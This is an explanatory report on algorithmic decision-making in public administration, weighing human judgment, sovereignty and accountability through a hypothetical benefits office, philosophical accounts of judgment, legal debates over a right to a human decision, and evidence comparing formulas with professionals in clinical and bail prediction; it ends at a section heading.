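# Human judgment, sovereignty and institutional accountability when algorithms decide

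## What does it mean for an algorithm to decide, and what is said to be at risk?

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computer procedure to make or heavily influence a decision about a person or a policy. Governments use such procedures to calculate benefit payments, select tax returns for audit and estimate which offenders will reoffend. Banks use them to approve loans, and employers use them to screen job applications. Defenders say the procedures are fast and cheap and treat similar cases alike. Critics say they endanger human judgment of particular cases, the self-rule of individuals, peoples and states, and the ability of institutions to answer for what they do.

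### What counts as an algorithmic decision

An algorithm is a list of instructions that turns an input into an output, and a person can follow one by hand. The dispute is about algorithms that computers run, often without artificial intelligence. Automated decision-making is older than AI, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter in a Senate inquiry report. The chapter quotes Commonwealth Ombudsman guidance that covers both software that calculates a payment using a formula in legislation and tools that use machine learning to predict. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also counts fixed rules and ordinary programmed logic as automated decision-making, along with machine learning.

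The words "or to shape heavily" matter because rules differ on whether they cover systems that only assist an official. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to avoid decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If an official signs off on every case, an agency can argue that its decisions are not solely automated. Canada's federal directive applies to systems that either replace or assist an official's judgment. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, producing a score or summary that an officer sees while deciding is enough to bring a system within the directive.

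The wider definition is justified because officials may follow a tool even when the final decision is theirs. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began to use a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS proposes a presumption that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were running by itself. It does not class every recommendation system as an automated decision-maker. Reliance is a matter of degree, and one workable test is how often the official would have decided differently if the software had produced a different output.

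### Rules, predictions and opacity

A rule-based system is software that applies rules people wrote in advance. If a statute grants a fixed sum to single adults whose income is below a threshold, a programmer can write that as code, and an expert can later retrace each step to the result. The difficulty comes earlier, when someone has to decide what a vague phrase in the statute, such as "living together", will mean for all future cases at once.

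A predictive system is software that estimates an outcome from patterns in past data. To build one that detects overpaid benefits, a developer gathers old claims, each labeled with whether investigators found an overpayment. The software adjusts a formula until its estimates fit those labels as closely as possible. The developer then tests the formula on other old claims that it was not fitted to, and if the results are good enough, the benefits office runs it on new ones. If people who moved house twice in a year turned up often among past overpayments, the formula will rate new claims from such people as more likely to be overpaid, even if nobody wrote a rule to that effect.

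A predictive system produces a correlation about a class of people whose records resemble the one being scored. It does not explain why the records are alike. A score also doesn't stop anyone's payment until someone chooses the number at which the office will act, so most predictive systems in government apply a rule as the last step.

Complaints about "transparency" often combine two separate problems. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes concerns about hiddenness, the covert collection and use of people's data, from concerns about opacity, the use of systems whose workings human reason cannot follow. Opacity can persist even when nothing is secret. If a vendor treats a six-line scorecard as a trade secret, a court can order the vendor to hand it over, and anyone can then read it. But publishing a formula with a million adjustable numbers would hardly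 help someone understand their bad score.

Predictive systems tend to be more opaque than rule-based ones, but there are exceptions. That six-line scorecard may well be a predictive system, and a tax code written into software can contain thousands of interacting rules that few people could trace. Danaher borrows a more useful test from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, which is whether a person could explain the system's reasons in ordinary language. If no one can, an official who supervises the system may be poorly equipped to second-guess it.

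### A benefits office

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office buys software that scores every claimant from 0 to 100 for suspected overpayment. A score above 80 sends the file to a caseworker, who sees the score and a short summary and clicks to confirm or dismiss the flag. If she confirms it, payment stops.

One claimant works part-time, and her employer pays her every four weeks, so once a year two pay days fall in the same calendar month. Her income for that month appears to double, which pushes her score over the threshold for a flag. The office has not overpaid her, but the caseworker confirms the flag, and the claimant finds out when her rent is due.

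Mistakes like this can be common even when the software is good. Suppose the office serves 100,000 claimants and has overpaid 2,000 of them. Software that catches 80 per cent of the overpaid and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else will produce 1,600 correct flags and 4,900 wrong ones. About three in four flagged claimants owe nothing, and whether they keep their income depends on what the caseworker does with the flag.

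| Who | Part in the decision | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Voted for the statute that lets the agency stop and recover overpayments | The statute, which does not mention scores |
| Minister | Approved the purchase and speaks for the agency in parliament | The expected savings |
| Agency | Bought the software and set the cut-off at 80 | The number of flags and the money recovered |
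| Vendor | Built the formula and maintains it | How the formula works, as far as anyone does |
| Caseworker | Confirms or dismisses each flag | The score and the summary |
| Claimant | Loses the payment | Her pay slips, and later a letter |

### Where the person stands

Danaher borrows terms from the debate about robotic weapons, by way of the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, and applies them to public administration. With a human in the loop, a person must act before the system's output takes effect. The benefits office works this way, since nothing happens to the payment until the caseworker clicks. With a human on the loop, the software would stop payments by itself, while a supervisor watched and could reverse its decisions. With the human out of the loop, the software would stop payments with no official involved in the decision.

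The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" can be defined in different ways. Danaher illustrates them with a tax authority. In his in-the-loop version, algorithms select people for audit only when an official requests it. In his on-the-loop version, the software sorts through data constantly and issues recommendations or even court summonses unprompted, and officials choose whether to carry them out. By that illustration, the benefits office has a human on the loop, because its software picks targets without waiting for a request. This report instead applies the labels according to whether the output can take effect before a person acts. Two people who agree on every fact about an office may therefore label it differently, so it helps to ask which step the person controls.

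Some lawyers use "human in the loop" even more broadly. EU rules on online platforms call for appropriately qualified staff in the handling of complaints, so a person becomes involved only after software has removed a post. An essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) counts this as a human in the loop, though only after the fact, and questions whether a person's mere presence implies accountability or is largely symbolic. Contestation is a clearer term for such a complaint procedure, which lets an affected person challenge a decision and have it changed. Our claimant could have a right of appeal under any of the loop arrangements, or under none of them.

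Human oversight, the wider term, covers any arrangement that gives named people the task of monitoring, correcting or overriding a system. An arrangement can fit any of these terms even if the people do the task badly. A caseworker counts as a human in the loop whether she has four minutes for each file or a full morning. In both cases, a known hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt.

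### Three principles

Defenders of the principle of human judgment want individual justice, which means that someone assesses a case on its own merits and not only as a member of a class. They also want officials to keep their discretion, the authority to choose among lawful outcomes in a particular case. They ask who weighed the part-time worker's case. The software placed her among people whose income had jumped, but anyone who read her pay slips would have noticed the two pay days. Lawyers already have a version of this demand. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025), which drafts Australia's federal bills, the country's Senate committees check whether an automated system might fetter discretion by holding a decision to fixed criteria where the merits of the individual case should count.

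Sovereignty concerns where power comes from and who controls it. Personal sovereignty is a person's authority over their own life. Popular sovereignty is the principle that the people subject to public power must authorise and control it. Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or community to control the data, software and infrastructure it depends on. For the benefits office, the question is who authorised this power. Parliament let the agency stop overpayments, but no one voted for a cut-off of 80, and if the vendor withdraws its product, the office may no longer be able to run its own checks. Danaher has popular sovereignty in mind when he argues that "algocracy" threatens legitimacy. Algocracy is his term for governance in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do and understand, and legitimacy is the property that makes it rightful for a body to exercise coercive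 power.

Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or the affected citizen. Once the payment has stopped, it can be hard to establish who must answer for it, because each party can point elsewhere and may be telling the truth. The caseworker can point to the score, the vendor to a contract under which its software only advises, the agency to the caseworker's click, and the minister to the agency.

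An institution can satisfy one of these principles and fail another. The caseworker might read the whole file, telephone the employer and correctly conclude that a claimant was overpaid. If she then stops the payment before a hearing and no statute allows that, she has judged well but acted without authority. Parliament might debate the software and expressly approve it, while the contract forbids the agency to disclose how it works and no tribunal can hear a complaint. The power is then authorised, but nobody can make its users answer for it. A minister might also explain the scheme to parliament in detail and resign over its errors, although no one ever looked at the part-time worker's pay slips.

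Distinguishing these risks matters in practice because they need different remedies. Passing a missing statute, for example, does not ensure that caseworkers read the files, which may require hiring more of them. Opacity adds to all of these risks because caseworkers cannot weigh reasons they cannot follow, voters cannot control a system they do not understand, and an agency cannot explain to a court what its own staff do not know.

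All three principles are older than computers, and officials can violate them without one. A caseworker with a paper checklist could stop the same payment for the same bad reason. Two caseworkers may treat identical files differently, and many officials never answer for their mistakes. Sceptics add that some supposed gaps in responsibility don't exist, since somebody bought the software and somebody set the cut-off. Critics of automation should therefore compare it with how the office actually ran before the software arrived, including its failings.

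### A current concern in several traditions

Lawmakers and regulators are now working on these questions. In Australia, Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) reached parliament on 7 September as a private member's bill. It would create a mandatory framework for automated decisions in government. Chaney presents it as overdue because a royal commission recommended legislation of this kind in July 2023, after finding that Robodebt, an automated debt recovery scheme, was unlawful. Pollock (2026) reports in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* that in July the government gave the Attorney-General the lead on its own framework for federal agencies. A separate transparency duty for agencies and companies under Australia's Privacy Act starts on 10 December 2026, according to a briefing by the law firm MinterEllison, *OAIC seeks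 feedback on automated decision-making* (2026). In Europe, the EDPS (2026) issued a checklist in May on human intervention, with more formal and robust oversight for systems that pose a high risk to people's rights.

Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* the same month, on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). An encyclical is a letter of papal teaching, and this one is on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers, from which modern Catholic social teaching largely descends.

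Leo discusses public decisions in paragraphs 102 to 107. He warns that political responsibility is lost when an algorithm selects who is worthy, and he defines accountability as identifying who must account for decisions. Neither claim needs a religious premise. The warning concerns what happens to politics when office-holders hand over a choice that they would otherwise have to defend. A sceptic would reply that the responsibility in the benefits office is merely hard to see, because the minister approved the purchase and the agency picked the number 80. Leo's definition of accountability requires less than the one given above. Identifying who must account for the stopped payment is necessary, but the claimant also needs a forum with the power to question that person and impose consequences.

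The word "worthy" introduces the theology. Catholic teaching holds that God created every human being in his image, and that each person therefore has a dignity that no performance can raise or lower. On that view, ranking people by worth is mistaken in principle, however accurate the data. A secular critic would need another basis for the same conclusion, perhaps the equal standing of citizens. A benefits agency would reply that it measures the likelihood of an overpayment, not anyone's worth. That reply has some force when the score only opens an inquiry, but less when the score in effect determines who goes without money for the rent.

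## What is human judgment, and what would be lost without it?

Judgment is the ability to work out what a particular case requires when no rule settles it, or when the rule that applies seems to give the wrong answer. Most people agree that good officials have this ability, but philosophers disagree about what it consists of, and so about whether a machine could have it.

A small case helps to compare their accounts. A benefits office gives claimants 30 days to return a form and stops paying anyone who misses the deadline. The regulation excuses lateness caused by a hospital stay or a postal failure, but does not mention bereavement. One claimant's husband dies on day 20, and she sends the form on day 41 with a letter explaining what happened.

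### Repairing a general rule

This claimant needs what Aristotle called equity. Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* describes it as the correction of a law that goes wrong because it is general. Lawmakers have to speak in general terms, and cases arise that they did not foresee. In such a case, the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have done if he had been present and had known the facts. In the chapter *Of equity*, Aristotle compares such a ruling to the soft ruler that builders bent to the outline of each stone.

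An official who follows this advice will ask why the regulation excuses hospital stays. Presumably it does so because people in hospital cannot deal with forms, and a newly widowed woman may be in a similar position. The official can then accept the form and see herself as completing the regulation. But she might be wrong, because parliament may have left bereavement out on purpose, after an earlier scheme with open-ended excuses collapsed under too many appeals. Equity therefore requires knowledge of the law's purpose as well as sympathy for the claimant.

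A rule-based system cannot make the correction, because its programmers fixed the two excuses in advance. But Aristotle's description of the task does not show that only a human could perform it.

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant distinguished determining judgment, which places a particular case under a concept the judge already has, from reflecting judgment, which starts with the particular case and has to find a concept for it. An official uses determining judgment to decide that day 41 is "late". Reflecting judgment begins when the official compares the widow's letter with the two listed excuses and looks for what they have in common. The official may arrive at a category that is not in the regulation, such as "events outside the claimant's control that leave her unable to act".

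Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that rules alone cannot settle how to apply even a known concept. Someone has to judge whether a rule fits the case, and if they used a second rule to decide, they would need a third to apply the second. Programmers avoid this regress by narrowing the inputs until there is nothing left to interpret. If a form carries a date stamp, for example, the software only has to subtract one date from another. Somebody did the interpreting earlier, when they chose which facts the form would record.

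Most predictive systems sort cases under labels that their developers supply, which resembles determining judgment. Some statistical methods group records by numerical similarity, without labels, but a person still has to decide whether the similarity matters for the purpose at hand.

Kant discussed reflecting judgment mainly in connection with beauty and with purpose in nature. The political theorist Hannah Arendt applied it to politics in lectures on Kant published after her death. On her reading, people judge a public matter by imagining how it looks from other people's positions, then offer an opinion they hope the others will share but cannot prove. The official would have to consider how her decision looks to the widow, to taxpayers, and to the man who filed on time while nursing a dying parent. A computer can list such viewpoints, but in Arendt's terms it lacks a place among the people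 who must live with the decision and argue about it. An official who clears eighty files a day may also do little of this imagining.

### Choosing and reckoning

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, drew a sharper distinction in a 1976 book. According to the summary in Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he separated deciding, a computation that people can program, from choosing, which comes from judgment and involves emotions and other non-mathematical factors. He allowed that artificial intelligence might be possible, but thought people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. His objection would hold even if computers made no more mistakes than people. It would apply to a program that excused the widow, because the program would have reached the same result as a compassionate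 person without having any compassion.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made commitment central to judgment, as Weizenbaum had done with human feeling. In his 2019 talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith uses "reckoning" for the calculating rationality that computers excel at. He describes judgment as dispassionate deliberation, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and suited to the situation. He argued that AI, as people then conceived it, came nowhere close to this. Language models have improved enormously since 2019, but better answers do not refute him, because his claim is about a thinker's stance towards the world. A person with judgment cares whether the husband really died and what will happen to the widow if the office gets it wrong.

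Because better answers from AI cannot refute Smith's claim about judgment, the claim is also hard to use when deciding whether to deploy AI. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, calls his conception highly idealised. She accepts that it may be the right standard for intelligence, but finds its implications for when and how to deploy AI less clear than he suggests. An agency choosing between software and a hurried clerk needs to know which will treat claimants better, and the clerk may also fall short of Smith's standard.

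### Individual justice

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues more specifically in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022) that a human must decide because only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. He understands individual justice strictly, so that it rules out any comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them.

Binns separates individual justice from consistency and from fairness or non-discrimination. An office that rejects every late form unread is consistent, and it may also be free of discrimination if lateness and good excuses are equally common in every group. But it denies the widow individual justice, because nobody considered her letter. An official who reads one letter carefully and leaves the rest to the software does justice to one claimant but treats claimants inconsistently. Binns himself notes that officials may apply human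 judgment unevenly. Claimants who have an adviser, or who write well, would probably get more of it.

In machine learning, the confusingly similar term "individual fairness" usually means that similar people should get similar results. It compares people with one another, so it is closer to consistency. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that it does not fundamentally conflict with fairness between groups. A system could satisfy both without anyone assessing a case on its own merits.

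Part of the reason for insisting on a human appears in an earlier essay. Binns (2018), in *Imagining Data, Between Laplace’s Demon and the Rule of Succession*, goes back to a formula that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for predicting from a bare record of past cases. If an outcome occurred in *s* of *n* past cases, and the observer knows nothing else, the probability that it will occur next time is

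(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Suppose the office has investigated 98 late forms and found no good excuse behind 90 of them. Laplace's formula gives 91/100, so the office should be 91 per cent confident that the next late claimant has no good excuse. Like any predictive score, the figure describes a class of claimants, whereas the widow either has a good excuse or does not. Modern systems use far more variables, but Binns argues that most of them still work on broadly the same principle, while the people who use them treat the output as if it came from complete knowledge of causes.

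Members of the public make a similar complaint. *'It's reducing a human being to a percentage'* (Binns et al., 2018) reports three studies of how people perceive justice in hypothetical automated decisions. Participants worried about generalisation, arbitrariness and indignity. One objected to a model that refused a man a loan by comparing him with past borrowers: "He isn't the same person".

Binns argues that developers may not be able to make a system catch the exceptions by adding data, because the data may never exist. Lenders have few repayment records for people with low credit scores, because they seldom lend to them. Similarly, an office that has always thrown late forms away cannot know which senders deserved more time. He adds that fair decisions can require people to imagine a world without existing injustices, for example by asking what qualification a woman would have earned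 at a college that did not discriminate. This is a strong argument against relying on past outcomes alone. It is weaker support for the claim that only people can do individual justice, because a system might work from the widow's letter without any record of what happened to earlier widows.

### Does every decision generalise?

Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar then at Harvard, thought that people who condemn generalisation generalise all day themselves. In Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), he describes buying a sports car. His insurer charges him for risks that most sports-car owners take, even though he could prove that he does not. Most people accept this as a fact of life.

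According to Schauer, experienced officials also generalise, but nobody can check how they do it. *Can Stereotyping, and Profiling, Ever Be Good Things?* (Herrington, 2004), a review of Schauer's book, gives the example of customs officers, who used rules of thumb before anyone wrote a profile down. A police officer's "sixth sense" is also a profile, one the officer has never stated. Once a profile is written down, others can test whether each factor predicts anything and argue about whether a factor such as race should be included.

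The official who accepts the widow's form is also relying on a generalisation, that newly bereaved people struggle with paperwork, which is true of many but not all of them. If she believes the letter because such letters have usually turned out to be honest, she is generalising from earlier cases too. Taken literally, Binns's definition of individual justice therefore describes something that no official does.

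A weaker version of the argument survives, because generalisations can be fixed before the claimant is heard or held provisionally and dropped when an official learns more. An official can telephone the widow, even if the insurer won't look at Schauer's proof. Schauer would answer that such openness is expensive and makes outcomes hard to predict, and Herrington reports that he considered strict rules almost always preferable to discretionary exemptions. Schauer accepted that rules cause injustice in individual cases, and his remedy was to keep revising them. Adding bereavement to the list would help later claimants, but not the widow whose payments have already stopped.

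Consistency also takes more judgment than the contrast between rules and discretion suggests. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) imagine a mortgage lender whose algorithm predicts defaults accurately. A single mother who has gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare gets the same risk estimate as an applicant who never faced such an unjust obstacle, and the lender rejects both. If only risk matters, the lender has treated like cases alike. But they argue that the cases differ in a morally relevant way, and that people have to deliberate about such differences because a more accurate prediction would not reveal them. A commercial lender might reply that it only needs to consider risk, but a benefits office cannot say that so easily. If the office has to examine the particulars before it knows which cases are alike, individual justice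 and consistency overlap.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Even if human judgment has a special value, people may not have a legal right to it. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and effects on society at large. He concludes that none of them supports a general right.

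Huq argues that where the law fixes the relevant facts in advance, a new fact cannot change the outcome, whoever decides. In the widow's case, if the regulation allows only two excuses, a human reviewer must refuse her too. Her letter matters only if the regulation also contains an open standard, such as "other good reason". Even then, Huq adds, officials who apply the standard thousands of times may settle into informal sub-rules. Critics may therefore be blaming the machine for a choice the legislature made. Aristotle would have let the judge supply the missing exception, but many modern officials lack the power to do so.

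Huq also thinks that individual review is a poor way to repair a faulty tool. If the tool omits a fact that matters, the agency should add it, since correcting one decision leaves the flaw in place for everyone else. He rejects the complaint that machine decisions lack reasons, because the people who chose the tool's goals and training data had reasons and built them in before the tool ran. That is a fair description of a general policy, but it offers less to the widow, because none of those reasons were about her.

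Huq's most careful concession uses an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner is out, and believes the screen is blue because of that figure. A friend walks past, looks at the screen and believes it is blue. If the screen was in fact another colour, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend's mistake needs an explanation, perhaps poor eyesight, because her belief depended on what the screen actually showed. Huq thinks this difference is unimportant for predictions, such as whether a defendant will return for trial. He thinks it matters more when the state holds someone responsible for a past event, because a penalty that does not depend on what people did gives them no reason to behave well. He then sets the point aside because he considers deterrence the state's interest, not the individual's.

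The late form is awkward for him because whether the widow had a good excuse is a question about the past, and the office's 91 per cent is the same kind of evidence as the owner's nine-tenths. People also have an interest in being judged on evidence that depends on their own conduct. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Katrina Geddes (2022), of New York University's law school, imagines a concert at which 99 per cent of the audience did not buy a ticket. If prosecutors rely on that figure to charge a woman who did buy one, her decision to pay has made no difference to what happens to her. Geddes treats this as a loss of autonomy. It is a good reason to demand evidence about the person, but it does not establish who must weigh that evidence. Huq observes that a machine can receive individual evidence while an official relies on statistics.

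Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, at least where machines work well. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* puts his position more broadly, as a right to better decisions by humans or machines. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the European version of the right has failed on every ground, including dignity, and proposes that the law foster human agency by other means. Binns could accept much of this, because individual justice may depend on human judgment even if giving every claimant a right to it would be too costly or work badly.

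### Being treated as a statistic

According to the dignity argument, even an accurate decision can wrong a person if it is based on how other people behaved. The argument is usually based on Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Huq cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court relied on human dignity to strike down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked aircraft in certain circumstances. The court objected to the state treating people as objects and depriving them of their rights. Leaving a letter unread is far less extreme, so the argument needs to be stated more precisely.

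*Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (Jorgensen, 2021) compares several accounts of what it means to treat a defendant as an individual. Defining it as personal treatment is inadequate, because an algorithm with many variables can tailor a sentence more closely than a table of broad categories can. Defining it as respect is more promising. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that detaining people on a statistical prediction, however accurate, is unjust because it denies their claim to equal respect. Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, argued that respect means treating a defendant as someone who determines his own actions, even when observers can guess what he will do.

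Renée Jorgensen adds that before intentionally harming someone, a decider needs resilient confidence, meaning that hardly any new information could bring it below the required level. The office's 91 per cent fails this test, since a single death certificate would overturn it. Stopping the payment without opening the envelope is therefore reckless as well as disrespectful.

None of this yet requires a human to decide. Jorgensen herself thinks the right to individual treatment protects a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. She would permit predictive tools in principle if people can see which factors count and can control them, and if any burdens they cannot avoid fall fairly or bring greater benefits to the same people. She is writing about criminal justice, but bereavement is also clearly beyond anyone's control. A system that met her conditions would not wrong the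 widow. The case for a human decider needs the further premise that officials owe a person in trouble their own attention. Many people believe this, but an official who stamps "refused" without looking up gives the widow no more attention than software would.

### Mercy, prejudice and noise

Mercy is different from equity. The widow can argue that the rule should have excused her. Another claimant forgot to send in the form, and without the payment he cannot feed his children. The rule applies to him correctly, and an official who lets him off shows mercy. Aristotle's equitable person shows a trace of this, because he is ready to take less than his due even when the law is on his side.

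Mercy raises an old puzzle. If the forgetful claimant deserves leniency, granting it is only justice, and if he doesn't, it seems unfair to everyone the office refused. A private creditor can answer that the money is hers to forgive, but an official forgives on the public's behalf and needs authority to do so. Nobody would call software merciful for waiving one late form in twenty at random, because defenders of mercy value the possibility that someone who could enforce the rule may decide not to.

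When officials have room to show mercy, their prejudices can also affect their decisions. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks has argued that welfare systems without empathy are more open to bias against minorities and women. Huq replies that giving the same officials more discretion would let their biases in, and that an agency can correct a central tool more easily than the habits of hundreds of staff.

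Discretion also produces variation that has nothing to do with prejudice. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave this its standard treatment in *Noise* (2021). Bias, in their terms, is an average error in one direction. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same problem. Some officials are stricter than others across the board, some are strict about particular kinds of case, and the same official may decide differently on another day. If larger errors count for disproportionately more, the two kinds of error combine simply:

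average squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose that a bereavement merits four extra weeks, and that three officials given the same file grant one, three and eight weeks. The average grant is four weeks, so the officials' bias is zero. But their individual errors are three, one and four weeks, and the average of the squared errors is about 8.7. In practice these errors would not cancel out, because each would affect a different family.

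A fixed rule that grants no extension has no noise, but it is wrong by four weeks every time. Its mean squared error is 16, so the erratic officials do better in this example. If they had granted zero, zero and twelve weeks, their mean squared error would have been 32, and the rule would have done better. Finding out which pattern real offices resemble requires measurement.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend testing for noise by giving officials an identical file. Defenders of discretion sometimes attribute apparent noise to sensitivity to real differences between cases, which may explain variation in an agency's ordinary records but cannot explain disagreement over the same file. Their equation is limited, however, because it measures error against a correct answer. One can at least argue about what the lawmaker would have wanted for the widow, but there may be no correct amount of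 mercy for the man who forgot. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) make the related objection that arguments for machines based on human failings leave out the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people.

### One late form, four ways to decide it

Under a fixed rule, the office counts 41 days, finds neither listed excuse and refuses. Anyone could have predicted this result, and it is the same for everyone in the same position. The source of the harshness is also easy to find, so a campaigner can show parliament which line to amend. Parliament might then add bereavement to the list, but the office would still have to refuse someone with a different unlisted excuse, such as a house fire.

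A predictive score estimates how likely a late claimant is to have a good excuse, using facts such as how many days late the claim is and whether the claimant has been late before. The widow's letter has no effect unless someone has turned its contents into a variable. If the office followed Huq's advice and added a link to the register of deaths, the score would probably favour her. It would also favour a man who had not spoken to his wife for years before she died, but it would not help a woman whose closest friend had died.

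A language model can read the letter itself. If its instructions tell it to consider exceptions, it may well identify what the two listed excuses have in common, compare bereavement with them, recommend accepting it and draft reasons that a lawyer would find respectable. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a similar tool planned in Nevada, which would draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. The aim is to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. At least one human referee would review each draft and sign it if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would revise it and the agency would investigate the discrepancy.

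The model's weaknesses differ from those of the score. Its stated reasons may not describe the computation that produced the recommendation, a weakness officials partly share because they also rationalise their decisions afterwards. If the model treats bereavement wrongly, the same error could recur in every file.

An official can call the widow, ask what the past three weeks have been like and accept the form. If the regulation has a clause allowing other good reasons, the official can do this lawfully and explain her decision to a tribunal. If the regulation allows only the reasons it lists, she must refuse the form or break the law. The official may also be tired, suspicious of widows who write too well, or limited to four minutes for the case.

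Once a system can handle exceptions and state reasons, Aristotle's account of judgment and much of Kant's no longer clearly separate people from machines. They describe work that judgment does, and a language model can do much of that work in ordinary cases. It may do worse on a case unlike anything people have written about, where it would have to find a new category and identify why the category mattered, though officials often fail at that too. Huq grants human deciders a related advantage, in that a law that leaves decisions to people can leave some of its aims open and let them develop, while a developer has to specify a machine-learning tool's goal fully. But he had supervised prediction in mind, and written instructions to a language model can be as vague as a statute. The model then determines what the vague words mean, which is a reason to care about who takes responsibility for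 the answer.

A language model relies on patterns in earlier text, so it cannot assess a case without generalising, but Schauer showed that officials cannot either. The part of Binns's argument that survives is the demand that someone hear the claimant before settling the grounds for the decision. A model that processes her letter partly meets that demand, and comes closer to meeting it than leaving late forms unread did.

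The accounts of Arendt, Weizenbaum and Smith still distinguish human judgment from a language model's, because they concern who decides more than what the answer is. The official lives under the same laws as the widow, can be ashamed of a cruel refusal and can take responsibility for a generous exception. On present evidence, there is no good reason to think that any of this is true of a language model. Mercy also depends on who decides, since it requires someone who has the authority to enforce the rule and chooses not to. So does the version of the dignity argument in which the widow is entitled to another person's attention.

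That difference is worth having only where the official has the time to read the letter and the legal power to act on it. In a closed scheme she has no such power, and an agency that wanted to help widows would do better to change the regulation. A referee who signs a draft after five minutes has taken formal responsibility for the ruling but may have exercised very little judgment.

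## Do people judge better than algorithms, and what happens when they work together?

In most published comparisons, a formula predicts at least as well as a trained professional who has the same information. Professionals who receive a computer's advice usually do better than they would alone, but the pair tends to do worse than the better of the two would alone. These studies measure accuracy against something researchers can check later, such as whether a defendant came back to court. Researchers can't check a merciful decision this way, so the evidence covers only part of what officials do.

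### Clinicians and formulas

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about a patient from the same facts, such as test scores and a medical history. A clinician can weigh the facts in her head, or a formula can combine them in a fixed way. Meehl reviewed the studies then available and found that the formula usually did as well or better.

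Later reviews supported his conclusion. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled comparisons from research on human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average, and did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In many of the others the two were about equally accurate, and clinicians did clearly better in only a few.

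Part of the explanation is that human judgment is noisy, whereas a formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time. People are also better at collecting information than at combining it. A nurse may notice that a patient is confused, but a formula can use this only if somebody enters it.

Meehl saw one clear case for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone learns that he has broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but this one means he won't go. The widow's letter to the benefits office contained a fact of this kind. But people who are free to make such exceptions may make them too often. Bail courts have given researchers the best opportunity to test whether they do.

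### Outcomes that nobody observes

Bail judges in the United States decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based largely on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on past cases from New York City and compared its choices with the judges'.

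In one simulation, following the model cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Violent crime fell too, and a court could have made these gains while reducing racial disparities. These are estimates, because no court released anyone on the model's advice.

Such estimates face what economists call the selective-labels problem. Researchers can observe whether a defendant returns to court only if a judge released him. If the model would have released a defendant whom the judge jailed, no record shows whether he would have returned.

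Suppose 100 defendants have the same low risk score. Judges release 80 of them, and 12 of the 80 miss a court date or commit a new offence, a misconduct rate of 15 per cent. The rate for all 100 could be as low as 12 per cent, if none of the 20 in jail would have misbehaved, or as high as 32 per cent, if all of them would have. Anyone who applies the 15 per cent to the whole group assumes that the jailed defendants were no riskier than those released. But the judges may have noticed real danger signs that the score left out, in which case the 15 per cent is too low for the whole group and makes the model look safer than it is.

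Researchers can get around this where courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, for example by who is on shift. Each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants, so a lenient judge's results are evidence of how the people a strict judge would have jailed behave when released. Suppose a judge who releases 80 per cent of low-scoring defendants sees 15 per cent misconduct, and another who releases 90 per cent sees 17 per cent. If the trend continues, a judge who released everyone would see 19 per cent. The method is most reliable when some judges already release nearly everyone in the group, because the researchers then don't have to extend the trend far.

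### What bail judges do with a risk score

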